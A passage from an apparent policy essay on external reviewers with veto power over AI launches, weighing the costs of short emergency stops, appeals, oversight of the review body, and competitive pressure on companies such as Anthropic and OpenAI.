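The calculation supports a veto that is limited to severe dangers and short by default. If an emergency stop lasts two weeks and costs $10 million, the same mistakes cost $98 million, and the harm needed to justify the veto falls to about $54 million. Allowing appeals to people who did not make the original decision would reduce the mistakes further. Rosenbacke and colleagues include both protections in their plan, along with fixed terms for supervisors.

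They also worry about the opposite failure, in which reviewers use their powers too rarely. The Swiss financial regulator was concerned about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act as well as their refusals. In the companies covered in earlier sections, it is also much easier to find reviewers who refused too rarely, or whom executives bypassed, than reviewers who blocked useful work. This is only moderate evidence, since few of those reviewers had a strong veto to misuse.

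A body whose members answer only to one another raises the same difficulty as Anthropic's trustees, because anyone with the power to replace a bad body could also use it to punish a good one. Giving that power to a court or a legislature, and requiring it to publish its reasons, would at least keep the power away from the executives whose launch the body could block. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely mainly on publicity, and would dissolve the body if no company or fund took part within two years.

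The fear of losing to less careful competitors, which was part of Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge to pause, is harder to address. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the contract should take effect only when a set number of companies have signed, as some treaties do. If there were five leading companies and the threshold were four, the first three could sign without slowing down, so their signatures would be weak evidence that they were willing to obey. The fourth company would have to accept limits on all four while the fifth remained free.

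They also argue that strong review can be good for business, because a hospital or bank can adopt an AI system faster if it can show who checked it. This may be true of cautious customers, but the argument is not backed by sales figures, and they admit that the first company to accept the cost will gain nothing unless buyers and investors ask for such review. A law covering every developer would remove most of the disadvantage within one country, but it would not bind foreign competitors.

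How much a delay harms a company also depends on how close its competitors are and how long the delay lasts. A company seldom loses its position over a two-week stop, and OpenAI still released Astra soon after its August pause. A veto that could hold back a company's best model for a year would be a much greater sacrifice, and executives could fairly ask for a higher standard of proof and a second opinion before a reviewer imposed it.
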